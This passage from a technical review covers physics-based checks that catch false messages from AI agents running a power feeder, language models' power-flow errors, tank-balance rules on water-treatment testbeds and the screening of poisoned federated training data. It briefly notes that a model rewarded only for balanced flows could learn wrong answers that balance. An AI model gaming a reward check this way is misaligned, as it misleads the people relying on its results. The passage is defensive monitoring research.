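subject to 0.95 + m ≤ predicted voltage ≤ 1.05 − m at every bus.

Here m is a safety margin for errors in the prediction. The repaired action must also respect the limits of the batteries and generators. If no action can meet the voltage limits, the software allows a small violation but penalizes it heavily.

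Bahi and Masrur first calculated the margin from clean voltage estimates and got 0.0017 per unit. This margin covered only a third of the errors at steps that needed repair, because the voltage estimates were worse at those times. They then recalculated it from 319 repaired steps on the calibration days and got 0.0067 per unit, which lowers the upper voltage limit for a repaired action to about 1.043 per unit. The new margin covered 95.6% of the errors on the test days, close to the 95% target, but only 84% when they inserted errors into the forecaster or estimator.

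Almost all the remaining error came from the starting voltage, as in Xia's attacks with false solar telemetry. The typical error was 0.0028 per unit in the voltage estimate and 0.00005 in the predicted effect of the action.

Using the last verified voltages as replacements, as the software does for forecasts, would have required a margin of 0.032 because voltages on this feeder change quickly. On the validation days, which the team used to choose settings, repairs based on old voltages curtailed 1,434 MWh, compared with 158 MWh for the optimizer given the true state.

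The software also tries to identify the agent that made the original error. It identified the right one in 82% of steps with an inserted error. Always picking the first flagged agent in the chain was right only 65% of the time, because a false voltage or action can also make the earlier forecast look wrong.

### Detection on 52 test days

On the test days, when no error was in progress, each step had a 10% chance of starting one. Each error lasted one to four steps, and the later agents received the corrupted message. About 3.7% of the scored messages were false.

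The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are false, and recall is the share of false messages that the software flags. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.04 here. The scores for GridAnchor and the main alternatives were as follows.

| Method | All messages | Forecasts | Voltage estimates | Actions |
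|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridAnchor | 0.846 | 0.856 | 0.967 | 0.905 |
| Autoencoder (learns what normal messages look like) | 0.837 | 0.889 | 0.940 | 0.672 |
| Repeat and compare | 0.830 | 0.986 | 0.912 | 0.689 |
| Repeat and compare, knowing the tolerances | 0.874 | 0.956 | 0.826 | 0.705 |
| Fixed plausibility rules | 0.742 | 0.673 | 0.839 | 0.739 |
| State estimation with residual tests | 0.576 | 0.357 | 0.874 | 0.605 |
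| Digital twin | 0.458 | 0.051 | 0.870 | 0.662 |

GridAnchor's overall lead over the autoencoder, the best of six baselines, is too small to be meaningful. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −0.014 to 0.032. GridAnchor's advantage is in voltage estimates and actions, which physics ties closely to the measurements. Even the ordinary digital twin scored 0.870 on voltages, but it could not test the forecasts because it used them as inputs.

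### Repeating the calculation instead

A common way to check an AI system's output for errors is to repeat the task and see whether the answers agree. The repeat-and-compare check used five separately trained forecasters, five estimators and five sampled answers from the dispatcher. It did best on forecasts, because an error inserted into the forecaster's message stood out against five clean forecasts.

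Comparing repeated answers was weaker on actions. If the dispatcher receives a false forecast, asking it five times will probably produce five similar actions based on that forecast. A physical check can still show that the action would push a voltage too high.

Repeat-and-compare also detects harmless changes. In the tests, some inserted errors altered a message by less than the tolerance, so the message did not count as false. When each detector's threshold allowed 1% false alarms, these harmless changes caused all the false alarms from repeat-and-compare, but only 48% of GridAnchor's. GridAnchor had an advantage because it had learned the tolerances from its training examples.

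Bahi and Masrur therefore gave the tolerances to the repeat-and-compare check, which raised its overall score to 0.874. GridAnchor scored 0.846, but chance could explain the difference. GridAnchor still did better on voltages and actions, so they recommend physical checks for those and the repeat-and-compare check for forecasts.

The inserted errors probably make repetition look more effective than it would be in practice. The test corrupts a message after a working agent has produced it, so the copies of the agent used for comparison don't make the error. If the agent makes an error itself, copies trained on the same data may make it too.

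### Stale and drifting reports

GridAnchor did poorly on stale replays (0.224), which leave the numbers consistent with each other, and on drifts (0.438), which change them gradually. These scores compare each type of error with messages from steps without inserted errors, so they leave out the harmless changes that trouble repeat-and-compare. Repeat-and-compare scored above 0.93 on all eight types of error, and GridAnchor scored below the best baseline on each.

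A stale message is hard to detect because its numbers were all correct at the same earlier time. Suppose the forecaster repeats its message from half an hour ago, when the total load was the same but one village was using more power and another less. The forecast still balances against the substation meter, and each village's error may be too small to show in the voltages. A timestamp or sequence number would catch an ordinary replay more simply, although an agent could attach a new timestamp to old figures.

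In a drift, each report is close to the one before, so comparing consecutive steps reveals little. The residuals are about as large as ordinary errors, and the neural network has to learn from examples how a drift develops over time. When Bahi and Masrur left drifts out of the training data in one run, the score for drifts fell from 0.902 to 0.237. Leaving out stale replays reduced the score for stale replays from 0.174 to 0.043, while the scores for most other types barely changed. Even with drifts in the training data, the score for drifts ranged from 0.116 to 0.902 between training runs, so the average of 0.438 is a poor guide to how any one trained copy would perform.

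A low detection rate for drifts can be acceptable, because a small drift may be harmless. At the largest drift tested, eight times the usual error, GridAnchor flagged 27% of the drifting messages with its threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate. Only 27% of the drifting messages contained a claim beyond the tolerance. Repeat-and-compare flags any departure from its own calculation, so it gives earlier warning but also raises more alarms over harmless changes.

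### The agents' own errors

The agents also made mistakes that nobody had inserted. Over the 52 test days, the dispatcher stated a false curtailment total 18 times, and GridAnchor flagged all 18. The forecaster was wrong by more than the tolerance on 0.46% of its load values, which affected 17% of its messages. GridAnchor flagged only 27% of those wrong values. The estimator's voltages were always within tolerance.

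The curtailment statements are easy to test. The dispatcher's message contains both the settings and the stated total, so anyone who knows the available generation can check the total using only arithmetic.

A wrong load forecast for one bus is much harder to find. The average load on this feeder is about 110 kW at peak demand, so a forecast that is 20% too high for one such load puts the power balance off by 22 kW. The feeder can produce tens of megawatts of renewable power, and a 1% error in 10 MW of generation is 100 kW, enough to hide the forecast error. The effect on the nearest metered voltage may also be smaller than the meter's own error. A meter at that bus would provide the evidence needed to find the wrong forecast.

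Most of the natural errors were also small, with only 0.016% of load forecasts wrong by more than twice the tolerance. Repetition flagged 19% of these errors, no better than physics, because the five forecasters were trained on the same data and tended to make the same mistakes.

When Bahi and Masrur counted natural errors as well as inserted ones, GridAnchor's overall score fell from 0.846 to 0.457 and the autoencoder's from 0.837 to 0.489. The higher scores therefore mainly measure how well the detectors find deliberately inserted errors, and an operator should expect much weaker results on a forecaster's everyday mistakes.

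### Effect on the feeder

In a separate experiment, the agents' actions changed the simulated feeder, so a bad action affected the following steps. The experiment covered 16 test days across four seasons, with about 126 inserted errors in each of three runs. The baseline detectors used the same sequence of re-checks and repairs as GridAnchor. The safety filter adjusted every action to fit the voltage limits but did not check for false messages. A bus-step is one bus during one 15-minute step.

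| Method | Bus-steps outside the voltage limits | False actions carried out per run | Energy curtailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.0700% | 37.7 | 30.1 MWh |
| GridAnchor | 0 | 0 | 32.7 MWh |
| State estimation with residual tests | 0.0002% | 0 | 32.2 MWh |
| Digital twin | 0.0002% | 0 | 32.2 MWh |
| Repeat and compare | 0.0009% | 0.3 | 40.1 MWh |
| Autoencoder | 0.0119% | 6.3 | 38.8 MWh |
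| Safety filter | 0 | 0 | 50.0 MWh |
| Optimizer that knows the true state | 0 | 0 | 30.0 MWh |

Without protection, about 100 bus-steps per run were outside the limits. In the worst case, a scale slip by the dispatcher pushed the voltage at seven buses as high as 1.067 per unit. With GridAnchor, the highest voltage at the same step was 1.043 per unit.

The two simplest physical checks did almost as well, despite their low detection scores. Their 0.0002% amounts to about one bus outside the limits for a single step across all three runs. The many false forecasts they missed seldom led to a dangerous action, and the shared repair procedure dealt with most of those that did. Even with no protection, 90% of the inserted errors led to no false action. A standard twin check followed by a careful repair may therefore be enough for a utility mainly concerned with voltage limits.

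The safety filter, which always adjusts the action, was also safe but wasted more renewable energy. It curtailed two-thirds more than the optimizer, while GridAnchor curtailed 9% more. Operators also cannot use the filter to identify which agent has failed.

GridAnchor's perfect record may not hold over a longer period. On the 12 validation days, 0.0089% of bus-steps were outside the limits with GridAnchor, compared with 0.34% without protection. None of the differences between GridAnchor and the other detectors was statistically significant over 16 days.

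The detector also lost accuracy on a different network. On a simulated feeder with 122 buses, GridAnchor scored 0.719 without retraining and 0.788 with it, while repeat-and-compare scored 0.783. Bahi and Masrur advise recalibrating after any change to the agents, the meters or the network's layout. They had no field measurements to test with, and they caution that a full-sized language model may make different errors from their tiny dispatcher.

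### Scoring a language model by its power balance

A conservation law can also test a language model's answer without meter readings. The opening section showed this with the power-balance gaps that Rojas and colleagues measured. They also compared each model's line flows with a solver's correct answer. The table gives the average of both errors, in megawatts, for models without tools.

| Model | Balance gap, 14 buses | Flow error, 14 buses | Balance gap, 118 buses | Flow error, 118 buses |
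|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.58 | 5.23 | 95.19 | 67.83 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 2.29 | 60.66 | 53.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.17 | 3.13 | 83.05 | 98.79 |

The balance gap is useful because anyone can calculate it without knowing the correct flows. A large gap proves that the answer is wrong, but a smaller gap does not always mean a more accurate answer. On the 118-bus network, GPT-5.5 had a smaller gap than Claude Opus 4.7 but a larger flow error.

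Flows can balance at every bus and still be wrong. In the three-bus triangle from the section on state estimation, the correct flows are 50 MW from bus 1 to bus 2, 30 MW from bus 2 to bus 3, and 80 MW from bus 1 to bus 3. Suppose a model outputs 60, 40 and 70 MW instead. Bus 1 still sends out 130 MW, and buses 2 and 3 still receive 20 and 110 MW. But each line carries 10 MW per degree of angle difference between its ends, so the angle would have to fall by 10 degrees along the route through bus 2 and by 7 degrees along the direct line. No set of angles allows both, so a check on the angles exposes the error.

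Conversely, small errors in voltage or angle can leave a large balance gap in an answer that looks nearly right. If a model puts the angle at bus 3 half a degree too low, the calculated flow on each of the bus's two lines is 5 MW too high, which leaves a gap of 10 MW at that bus. Neural networks trained specifically to replace power-flow solvers have the same problem, which *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent* (2026) calls the accuracy–consistency gap. Its remedy is to adjust each prediction to fit the patterns found in correct training solutions. On a 2,224-bus model of Great Britain's grid, this reduced both the balance gaps and the voltage errors of all four neural networks tested.

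Other physical relations can catch errors in simpler calculations. Rojas and colleagues asked GPT-4o to add up three electrical loads. It correctly gave 900 watts of real power and 913.2 volt-amperes of apparent power, but put the reactive power at 100 vars. The square of apparent power equals the sum of the squares of real and reactive power, so the reactive power must be about 154.7 vars.

An energy balance can also expose a misleading result. In the vehicle-charging test by Rojas and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6's unaided schedules cost an average of $62.84 a day, compared with $100.83 for the solver's. They were cheaper only because they left far more of the requested energy undelivered.

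Even small networks have been difficult for unaided models. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (Chen, Huang and Sun, 2026) tested three older models on 50 problems on a three-bus network. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, coming within 5% of the correct power in 54% of cases. Giving it the data in a more structured format, with a written procedure to follow, reduced that share to 22%.

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (2026) found that training models on worked examples improved the format of their answers but hardly changed how often they satisfied the physical constraints. Rewarding them for meeting the constraints brought modest gains on some networks. If a developer used only the bus balance as the reward, a model could learn to produce flows that balance but are wrong, as in the three-bus example. The final check should therefore also use relations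 that were not part of the reward.

In the solver-based design that Rojas and colleagues recommend, the gate passes a result only if every physical residual is within its tolerance and every number in the written report matches the solver's output. They suggest tolerances for the report of 0.001 per unit for voltages, 1% for line flows and one cent for costs. If any check fails, the system should state what went wrong and withhold the numbers.

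## Tank balances in water treatment and distribution

A tank can store water, so its balance check has to follow the water level over time, whereas the check at a grid bus compares readings from the same instant because a bus cannot store power.

Water utilities have reason to want such a check, because an intruder who takes over a controller may also be able to falsify the readings it sends. In late 2023, CISA warned that intruders were exploiting Unitronics controllers at municipal water authorities, according to *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026).

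### The tank equation

For a tank with vertical sides, the balance equation becomes

A × (rate of change of level) = inflow − outflow,

where A is the tank's horizontal cross-section. Suppose A is 2 square metres and the flow meters show a net inflow of 3.6 cubic metres an hour, or 0.001 cubic metres a second. Spread over 2 square metres, that water raises the level by 0.5 mm every second. If the level sensor instead shows the water falling by 1 mm a second, the readings cannot all be right. A fall that fast would take a net outflow of 7.2 cubic metres an hour, so the level sensor and the flow meters disagree by 10.8 cubic metres an hour.

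A contradiction this large is detectable within five seconds. In that time the level should rise by 2.5 mm, but the reading falls by 5 mm, leaving a residual of −7.5 mm. If each level reading has a standard error of 1 mm, the difference between two readings has a standard error of about 1.4 mm, and the residual is more than five times that.

Smaller discrepancies take longer to find. If the reading rises by 0.4 mm a second instead of 0.5, the gap after five seconds is only 0.5 mm, well within the sensor's error. After five minutes it is 30 mm, while the error in the two level readings is still about 1.4 mm. But the comparison can't run indefinitely, because errors in the flow meters also add up. If the meters overstate the net flow by 1%, the predicted level will be 1.5 mm too high after five minutes and 432 mm too high after a day.

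Engineers usually pair the tank equation with a rule about pumps and valves. A running pump passes roughly its normal flow, and a stopped pump passes none. The residual is therefore the metered flow minus the normal flow when the pump is on, and the metered flow itself when the pump is off. The rule applies only after the pump has been on or off for a while, because the flow takes time to build up or die away after a switch.

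### Two recorded attacks on a treatment plant

Much of the evidence on these rules comes from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working plant in Singapore that researchers use to study attacks. It purifies about five gallons (19 litres) of water a minute in six stages, including chemical dosing, ultrafiltration and reverse osmosis. It has 51 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves). In December 2015, its operators recorded seven days of normal operation and then four days that included 36 attacks.

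Nijsse and colleagues used software to find the rules in part of the attack-free recording, rather than taking them from the plant's drawings. For each tank, the software looked for an equation that predicts the change in level over five seconds from the flow-meter readings, and kept the equation if it explained at least 60% of the variation. For the 2-square-metre tank in the example, each cubic metre per hour of net inflow should raise the level by about 0.7 mm in five seconds. The equation also has a constant term to absorb unmetered losses and sensor bias, so a steady leak during the recording would be treated as normal. The team set each tolerance at 1.5 times the residual that only one normal reading in a thousand exceeded.

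In attack 16, the attackers lowered a level sensor's reading by 1 mm a second while the flow meters showed the tank filling. These readings violated the tank balance in the same way as the example above.

In Attack 34, the attackers switched off pump P-101, and a standby pump, P-102, kept the water flowing. The software had linked the flow meter to P-101 alone, so it treated steady flow with P-101 off as a violation. The readings were consistent with physics, because P-102 was moving the water. A rule that covered both pumps would have raised no alarm. Under the narrower rule, an operator who switched to P-102 for routine maintenance would set off the same alarm as the attack.

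### How many attacks the rules catch

The rules work well for those two attacks but not for many others. Nijsse and colleagues cite Geumhwan Cho's 2026 audit of the whole SWaT attack record, in which rules mined from data flagged only 13 to 16 of the 36 attacks.

Their own count depended on how many rules the software kept. They also tested WADI, a companion testbed that imitates a city's water distribution network. They grouped the attacks by continuous period, which gave 35 on SWaT and 14 on WADI.

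| Testbed | Pump and valve rules | Tank balances | Attacks caught | Share of all attack readings in those attacks | Normal readings that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, five rules | 3 | 2 | 12 of 35 | 10% | 0.21% |
| SWaT, nine rules | 6 | 3 | 20 of 35 | 82% | 0.36% |
| WADI, seven rules | 7 | 0 | 3 of 14 | 20% | 0.14% |

Most of the jump from 10% to 82% comes from a single attack, which drained water through the ultrafiltration backwash for ten hours. It broke none of the first five rules. When the team let the software keep equations that explained only 40% of the variation, the new set included a balance for a tank in the fourth stage, and 89% of the readings during the attack violated it. The team loosened the settings after seeing that the first set had missed this attack, so the figure of 20 probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. A utility choosing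 its rules in advance would not know which attack to allow for.

A short attack is also easily counted as caught. Nijsse and colleagues counted an attack as caught if more than 1% of its readings broke a rule. They took one reading every five seconds, so a five-minute attack has 60 readings and a single violation is enough. With nine rules, about 0.36% of normal readings also break a rule. If those violations fell at random, roughly one in five normal five-minute periods would contain at least one.

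At the same rate, about 62 readings a day would violate the rules, so a control room would have to wait for repeated violations before acting. Nijsse and colleagues designed the rules mainly to screen the data that plants contribute to a shared detector, where an occasional violation matters less.

Some attacks escaped detection because they affected parts of the plant without enough meters. On WADI, the software found no reliable tank balance because the meters don't cover all the water that the simulated consumers draw. If an unknown amount is leaving the tank, almost any change in level is possible. Other attacks escaped because they changed the readings by no more than they vary in normal operation.

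Chemistry is another gap. Nijsse and colleagues left out SWaT's chemical analysers because the instruments' readings had drifted by up to 18 times their usual spread between the normal recording and the attack recording. The readings drifted because reagents ran down and probes became dirty. A rule with a fixed tolerance would have raised constant false alarms, but without the analysers, the rules cannot detect a false chemical reading on its own.

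### The BATADAL contest

Unmetered demand was also the central difficulty in BATADAL, a 2017 contest described in *The Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018). Seven teams from universities and industry tried to find attacks in simulated data from C-Town, a model of a real medium-sized water network with 429 pipes, 7 tanks and 11 pumps.

The teams received hourly readings of 43 variables: tank levels, pressures at the pumping stations and one valve, and the flow and on-off status of the pumps and valves. They did not receive data on customers' water use. One set of readings covered a year without attacks, and another contained seven attacks, only one of which the organizers had fully labelled. The organizers then ranked the entries on seven new attacks.

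In one of the practice attacks, false level readings kept two pumps running for 60 hours, until their tank overflowed. The attackers also altered the level that the operators saw, to hide the rise.

The score gave equal weight to speed and accuracy:

score = ½ × speed + ½ × accuracy

speed = 1 − average of (time to detect the attack ÷ duration of the attack)

accuracy = average of (share of attack hours flagged) and (share of safe hours not flagged).

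An entry that detected a ten-hour attack after five hours got the same credit for speed as one that detected a two-hour attack after one hour. The scoring favoured sensitivity because the organizers considered a missed attack worse than a false alarm. The last two rows of the table show what a program would score without using the data.

| Main method | Score |
|---|---|
| Hydraulic simulation compared with the readings | 0.970 |
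| Outlier tests, a neural network and a search for unusual combinations of readings | 0.949 |
| Search for unusual combinations of readings | 0.927 |
| Neural networks that forecast tank levels | 0.896 |
| Physical and operating rules, then a neural network | 0.802 |
| Control rules, statistical patterns and hydraulic relations | 0.773 |
| Classifier trained on labelled attacks | 0.534 |
| Always reporting an attack | 0.75 |
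| Never reporting an attack | 0.25 |

The winners, Mashor Housh and Ziv Ohar, were the only team to simulate the whole network. They first used the readings to estimate how much water customers were drawing at each point. They then ran EPANET, a standard program that calculates flows, pressures and tank levels in a pipe network, and looked for places where its results differed from the readings. Their entry detected six of the seven attacks immediately and the other a few hours after it began.

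Estimating demand made a balance possible where the outflow was unmetered. But the estimate comes from the same readings that the simulation then tests, so part of a falsification could be mistaken for a change in customers' water use, a risk familiar from state estimation. The risk was smaller in C-Town because demand there followed a regular pattern all year.

As Taormina and colleagues point out, the contest also favored simulation because the teams had the same computer model that the organizers had used to generate the data. The winners' simulation therefore matched the "real" network exactly. A working utility has only approximate figures for pipe roughness and pump performance, and may not know the true position of every valve. Its readings also contain noise and measurement errors.

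Methods that learned from data came close to the winner without a hydraulic model, and the third-placed entry raised as few false alarms as the winner. The fifth- and sixth-placed entries relied more on explicit rules. One found most of the attacks but raised many false alarms. The other raised few but stopped flagging attacks before they ended. Taormina and colleagues concluded that consistency checks and control rules should find the simplest attacks.

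Nijsse and colleagues later mined ten rules from the same data and tested them on six batches of readings into which they had inserted recorded attacks. The rules rejected all six batches, but accepted them all after a simulated attacker who knew the rules adjusted the readings to comply. A standard neural-network detector that the team had not tuned for C-Town flagged only about a third of the readings taken during attacks.

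### Rules drafted from plant documents

Software that learns rules from recordings can only find relations that appear in those recordings. A plant's documents contain more information, including diagrams of which pipes feed which tank and tables of what each sensor measures. *INVARLLM* (Abshari, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used language models to read these documents and propose the rules.

Part of their motivation was that some earlier methods turned each reading into a label such as "low" or "high" before looking for rules. A tank balance can't work with such labels, because a level may rise from 600 to 700 mm and be "high" throughout. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* reports that researchers at RWTH Aachen University also identified converting readings to labels as a weak point of monitoring software for industrial plants.

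The method of Abshari and colleagues has four steps:

1. A language model lists every device in the documents, summarizes each process and groups the readings that physics should connect.
2. It writes an equation for each group but leaves the coefficients blank, and discards any equation whose units do not match.
3. Conventional software tests each equation against recorded data, scoring from 0 to 1 how strongly the two sides depend on each other, and drops the weak ones.
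4. During operation, the software fits the coefficients afresh in each time window, typically 10 to 50 minutes long, and raises an alarm if the fit suddenly becomes much worse.

For SWaT's first tank, for example, one proposal was

rate of change of level = C₁ × (first flow meter) + C₂ × (second flow meter).

The full equation scored 0.56, above the cut-off of about 0.38. A version with only the second flow meter scored 0.35, so the software rejected it. The full equation later detected eight attacks.

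Five language models together proposed 80 different equations for SWaT and 74 for WADI, but only 38 and 12 survived the data test, so the test was essential. It can also remove sound ideas. One model proposed an equation that included both P-101 and its standby, P-102, which the documents show can feed the next stage. The software found no link between P-102 and the tank level, probably because a standby pump seldom runs in normal operation.

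The surviving equations detected 29 of the 36 attacks on SWaT and 13 of the 15 on WADI, and every alarm period overlapped an attack. Nijsse and colleagues detected only 20 attacks on SWaT, although the two studies counted differently. The rules also cover more of the plant. Neither study found a usable tank balance on WADI, but Abshari and colleagues could use other relations. Six of the WADI attacks broke a rule that compared a differential pressure meter with the two pressure meters on either side of it. That rule relies on redundant instruments and doesn't require knowing how much water consumers draw.

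The alarms were imprecise, which the count per attack does not show. On SWaT, only 11,993 of the 28,192 seconds that the software flagged, or 43%, fell within an attack. Abshari and colleagues raise this to 99% with two corrections. They ignore alarms that continue for up to one window after an attack ends, which is reasonable because such a window still contains some false data. They also count every second of the ten-hour attack as detected, although the software flagged only its beginning and end. There were 22 alarm periods for the 29 detected attacks, so some alarms must have covered more than one attack.

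The alarm stops for a while in the middle of the long attack because the software refits its coefficients. Once the fitting window contains only data from the attack, the software fits the false readings as well as it fitted the true ones. An operator who dismissed the first alarm might not get another for hours.

Refitting makes the rules tolerant of slow drift, and one of the equations that survived uses a chemical analyser of the kind that Nijsse and colleagues had to exclude. But the software then ignores the coefficient values that the tank equation requires. For a tank with an area of 2 square metres, C₁ must be 0.5 and C₂ must be −0.5, because each coefficient is one divided by the area, with a sign for the direction of flow. If a flow meter began reading half the true flow, the software could double that meter's coefficient and fit the data perfectly from then on. Comparing the fitted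 coefficients with the known area of the tank would expose the fault.

### A language model in the monitoring loop

Abshari and colleagues use language models only once, to draft the rules, whereas Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs*, keep one available while the plant runs. Their software replays SWaT data in 30-second windows and first applies four fixed rules, each for a type of attack, such as one that checks for several sensors going flat at once. If no rule matches, a language model examines the window and must answer in a set format, and a filter rejects any physically implausible answer.

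The system detected all four attacks in 1,400 time steps with no false alarms, while a common statistical detector found one and raised 273 false alarms. But the team had tuned the rules to those four attacks. A small open model and GPT-4.1-mini also produced identical results, which suggests that the detections came mostly from the fixed rules. Kampourakis and colleagues note that their twin contains no physical model of the plant and that adding one could help it detect impossible states.

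### Telling a false sensor from a false twin

A twin that learns from plant data may learn from false readings, so it can agree with a level sensor when both are wrong. If they disagree, either one could be wrong. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a tank balance to tell these cases apart.

BALLAST is a moving-target defence like those proposed for power grids, but it changes the network addresses of a plant's devices every few minutes instead of the settings of power lines. A change at a bad moment could delay a command to a pump or valve. Before each address change, a neural-network twin predicts how the tank levels and the acidity of the water will respond, and the system cancels the change if they might leave their safe range. An intruder who corrupted the twin could get the system to allow harmful changes.

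A separate monitor, which doesn't use the twin, calculates

residual = |rate of change of volume − expected inflow + expected outflow|.

The expected inflow is 2.5 cubic metres an hour when the inlet valve is open, and the expected outflow is 1.8 when the pump is on. The monitor reads the valve and pump states from the commands on the network and checks these flows against a meter, with a tolerance of 0.35 cubic metres an hour.

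When the valve is open and the pump is running, the tank should gain 0.7 cubic metres an hour. If the level readings imply a loss of 0.3, the residual is 1.0 and the balance fails. If the twin still agrees with the sensor, it has probably learned from false data. The monitor treats the twin and the sensors as agreeing if they differ by less than 5% of the safe range, which is 15 mm for the first tank. It interprets the combinations as follows.

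| Twin and sensors | Tank balance | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Holds | Nothing wrong |
| Agree | Fails | The sensor data is false and the twin has absorbed it |
| Begin to disagree within an hour | Holds | Someone has corrupted the twin |
| Drift apart over weeks | Holds | The equipment has aged and the twin needs updating |
| Disagree | Fails | Neither rule applies |

In simulated trials, the attacker could alter up to 10% of the records that the twin periodically relearns from. The corrupted twin approved a change that pushed the process out of its safe range in 78.5% of trials without the monitor and 12.1% of trials with it.

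The team also used mass balance to train the twin, penalizing it whenever its predicted levels did not match the flows. In 50 half-hour runs without an attack on the twin, the complete system always kept the process within the safe range, though this result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 5.8% per run. Without the penalty, the process left the safe range twice. All these runs used a simulator of SWaT instead of the plant itself.

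The monitor is independent of the twin but relies on the level sensor and the command records. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues state that it does not cover an attacker who falsifies both the sensor readings and the command records so that the balance still holds. They consider this attack outside their threat model because it would require access to both the stored data and the control logic.

They suggest adding a limit on how abruptly a tank's filling rate can change, and a comparison of the level sensor with a level calculated from the running total of metered flows. The comparison would also help with small, persistent errors. The tolerance of 0.35 cubic metres an hour is half the normal net inflow when the valve is open and the pump is running. In a tank with a base of 2 square metres, an error of that size would shift the level by 175 mm in an hour, more than half of the 300 mm safe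 range of SWaT's first tank. The comparison would reveal the error long before then.

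## Screening the training data that water plants contribute

False readings can mislead a plant's operators, and they can also spoil an attack detector trained on them. Nijsse and colleagues mined their tank and pump rules mainly to prevent the second problem. They wanted several plants to train one detector together without sharing their readings or having to trust each other's data.

### Training together without sharing readings

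A detector trained on one plant's data tends to do poorly elsewhere, because a single plant runs within a narrow range of conditions and has almost no recordings of attacks. Pooling data from many plants would help, but operators have reasons to refuse. CISA and its partners warn that a central store of operational data could help attackers plan more targeted damage, and that flow rates and pressures can reveal what a site is doing. Kumar, Soni and Upadhyay (2026) note in *Federated Transformer Model for Water Contamination Detection in Distributed Monitoring Systems* that utilities keep their sensor data separate for privacy and security, which makes it hard to build effective detectors.

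Federated learning trains a shared model on every plant's data without collecting the data in one place. A coordinator sends every plant the same model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each plant trains the model on its own readings and sends back only an update, the amount by which each parameter changed. The coordinator averages the updates, applies the average to the shared model and starts another round. If three plants raise a parameter by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the coordinator raises it by 0.3.

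The shared model in this study is an autoencoder, which compresses 50 seconds of readings into 24 numbers and then reconstructs the readings from them. After training on normal operation, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error sets off an alarm.

If one plant's training data contains readings from an attack, labelled as normal, the detector learns to reconstruct that attack accurately and raises no alarm when it happens. This can happen even with an honest plant, if an intruder was active while it was recording. Pinto, Donoso and Gutierrez (2026) list poisoned training data among the field's open problems in *Balancing the trilemma*, a survey of federated detectors for physical systems. They also found few tests on physical equipment.

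### Why the coordinator cannot see fabricated readings

The coordinator receives only parameter changes. If a plant computes an update from invented readings, the coordinator cannot work back from the update to check whether the tank levels matched the flows.

Most existing defences compare the updates with each other, assuming that honest updates are similar and a bad one will stand out. But *GShield* (2025) points out that honest updates vary widely when the participants' data differs. Water plants have different equipment, settings and daily cycles, so a poisoned update could easily look like one from an unusual but honest plant.

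Monitoring the detector's overall performance does not help much either. Nijsse and colleagues simulated ten plants, three of which contributed poisoned data meant to make the detector miss a few particular attacks. With simple averaging, including those three plants changed the detector's overall score only from 0.771 to 0.773, on a scale from 0 to 1, but reduced the share of readings it flagged during the targeted attacks from 19.8% to 13.3%.

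### The admission rule

Nijsse and colleagues therefore test the training data itself. Before a plant's update counts, its batch of readings has to satisfy the physical relations that normally hold there: the tank balances, and the rules that link pumps and valves to flows. The procedure has three steps:

1. Software mines the relations and their tolerances from a recording of normal operation, as in the previous section. It fits the relations on one stretch of data and sets the tolerances on another.
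2. It checks each row of a plant's batch, meaning all the readings from one moment. A row fails if any residual exceeds its tolerance.
3. It admits the batch only if at most 1% of the rows fail.

Each tolerance is 1.5 times the 99.9th percentile of the normal residuals, so if 999 out of 1,000 residuals for a tank are below 2 mm, the tolerance is 3 mm. The tolerances need separate data because an equation usually fits the data it came from better than other data, so tolerances set on the original data would be too tight.

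The 1% allowance is there because each rule has an occasional harmless failure, and across several rules these failures add up. Each simulated plant on SWaT, the treatment testbed, contributed 4,734 rows, so up to 47 rows per plant could fail within the allowance.

Rules learned from a recording are reliable only if the recording is clean. For an earlier method of this kind, described in *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection*, Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019) assume a log with no anomalies and suggest recording it while the plant is disconnected from the corporate network. Even a testbed's record of normal operation may need cleaning. SUTD, the Singapore university that runs the WADI testbed, reports on its data page, *Water Distribution (WaDi)*, that staff later removed readings taken while the plant was unstable.

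All ten simulated plants in the experiments were time slices of one testbed's recording, so a single set of rules suited them all. In a real federation, plants of different designs would each need their own rules, mined from a clean record. The coordinator could not inspect that record because the data is confidential, so a compromised record could produce rules that tolerate the compromise.

### Honest and fabricated batches

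The rule rejected none of the 25 honest batches, ten each from SWaT and WADI and five from the simulated C-Town network used in the BATADAL contest. In the worst batch, 0.51% of rows failed, about half the limit. This is encouraging, but 25 batches are too few to rule out a true rejection rate of up to about 11%, even if the batches were independent. The true rate could be even higher, because slices of the same recording are more alike than batches from separate plants would be.

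The team then fabricated batches that kept each instrument's readings plausible but broke the links between instruments. In one version, they shifted the pump and valve records by five minutes relative to everything else. In another, they multiplied all the flows by 1.3, so a pump that normally passes 2 cubic metres an hour appeared to pass 2.6. Checking each instrument separately could miss both. The average share of rows that failed the screening ranged from 22% to 99%, depending on the dataset and the type of fabrication.

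On SWaT and C-Town, the rule rejected every such batch. On WADI, where the software had found no usable tank balance, the rule accepted 3% of the batches with shifted pump records and 23.5% of those with scaled flows.

The check fails more clearly on genuine readings in the wrong order. When the team cut batches of genuine readings into twelve segments and rearranged them, only 0.12% to 0.36% of the rows failed, and the batches passed. The physics holds within each segment, so violations can occur only at the eleven joins in a batch of 1,000 rows. Counting failed rows is therefore a poor way to detect rearrangement. A signed log with timestamps would work better because it records the order of the readings. The study did not measure how much rearranged data harms the detector.

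### How much damage the rule prevents

To measure the benefit, Nijsse and colleagues had the three bad plants splice recordings of real SWaT attacks into their data. They compared three detectors: one trained by the seven honest plants alone, one trained with the poisoned data, and one trained with the admission rule in force. The share of damage removed is

1 − (honest − with rule) / (honest − poisoned),

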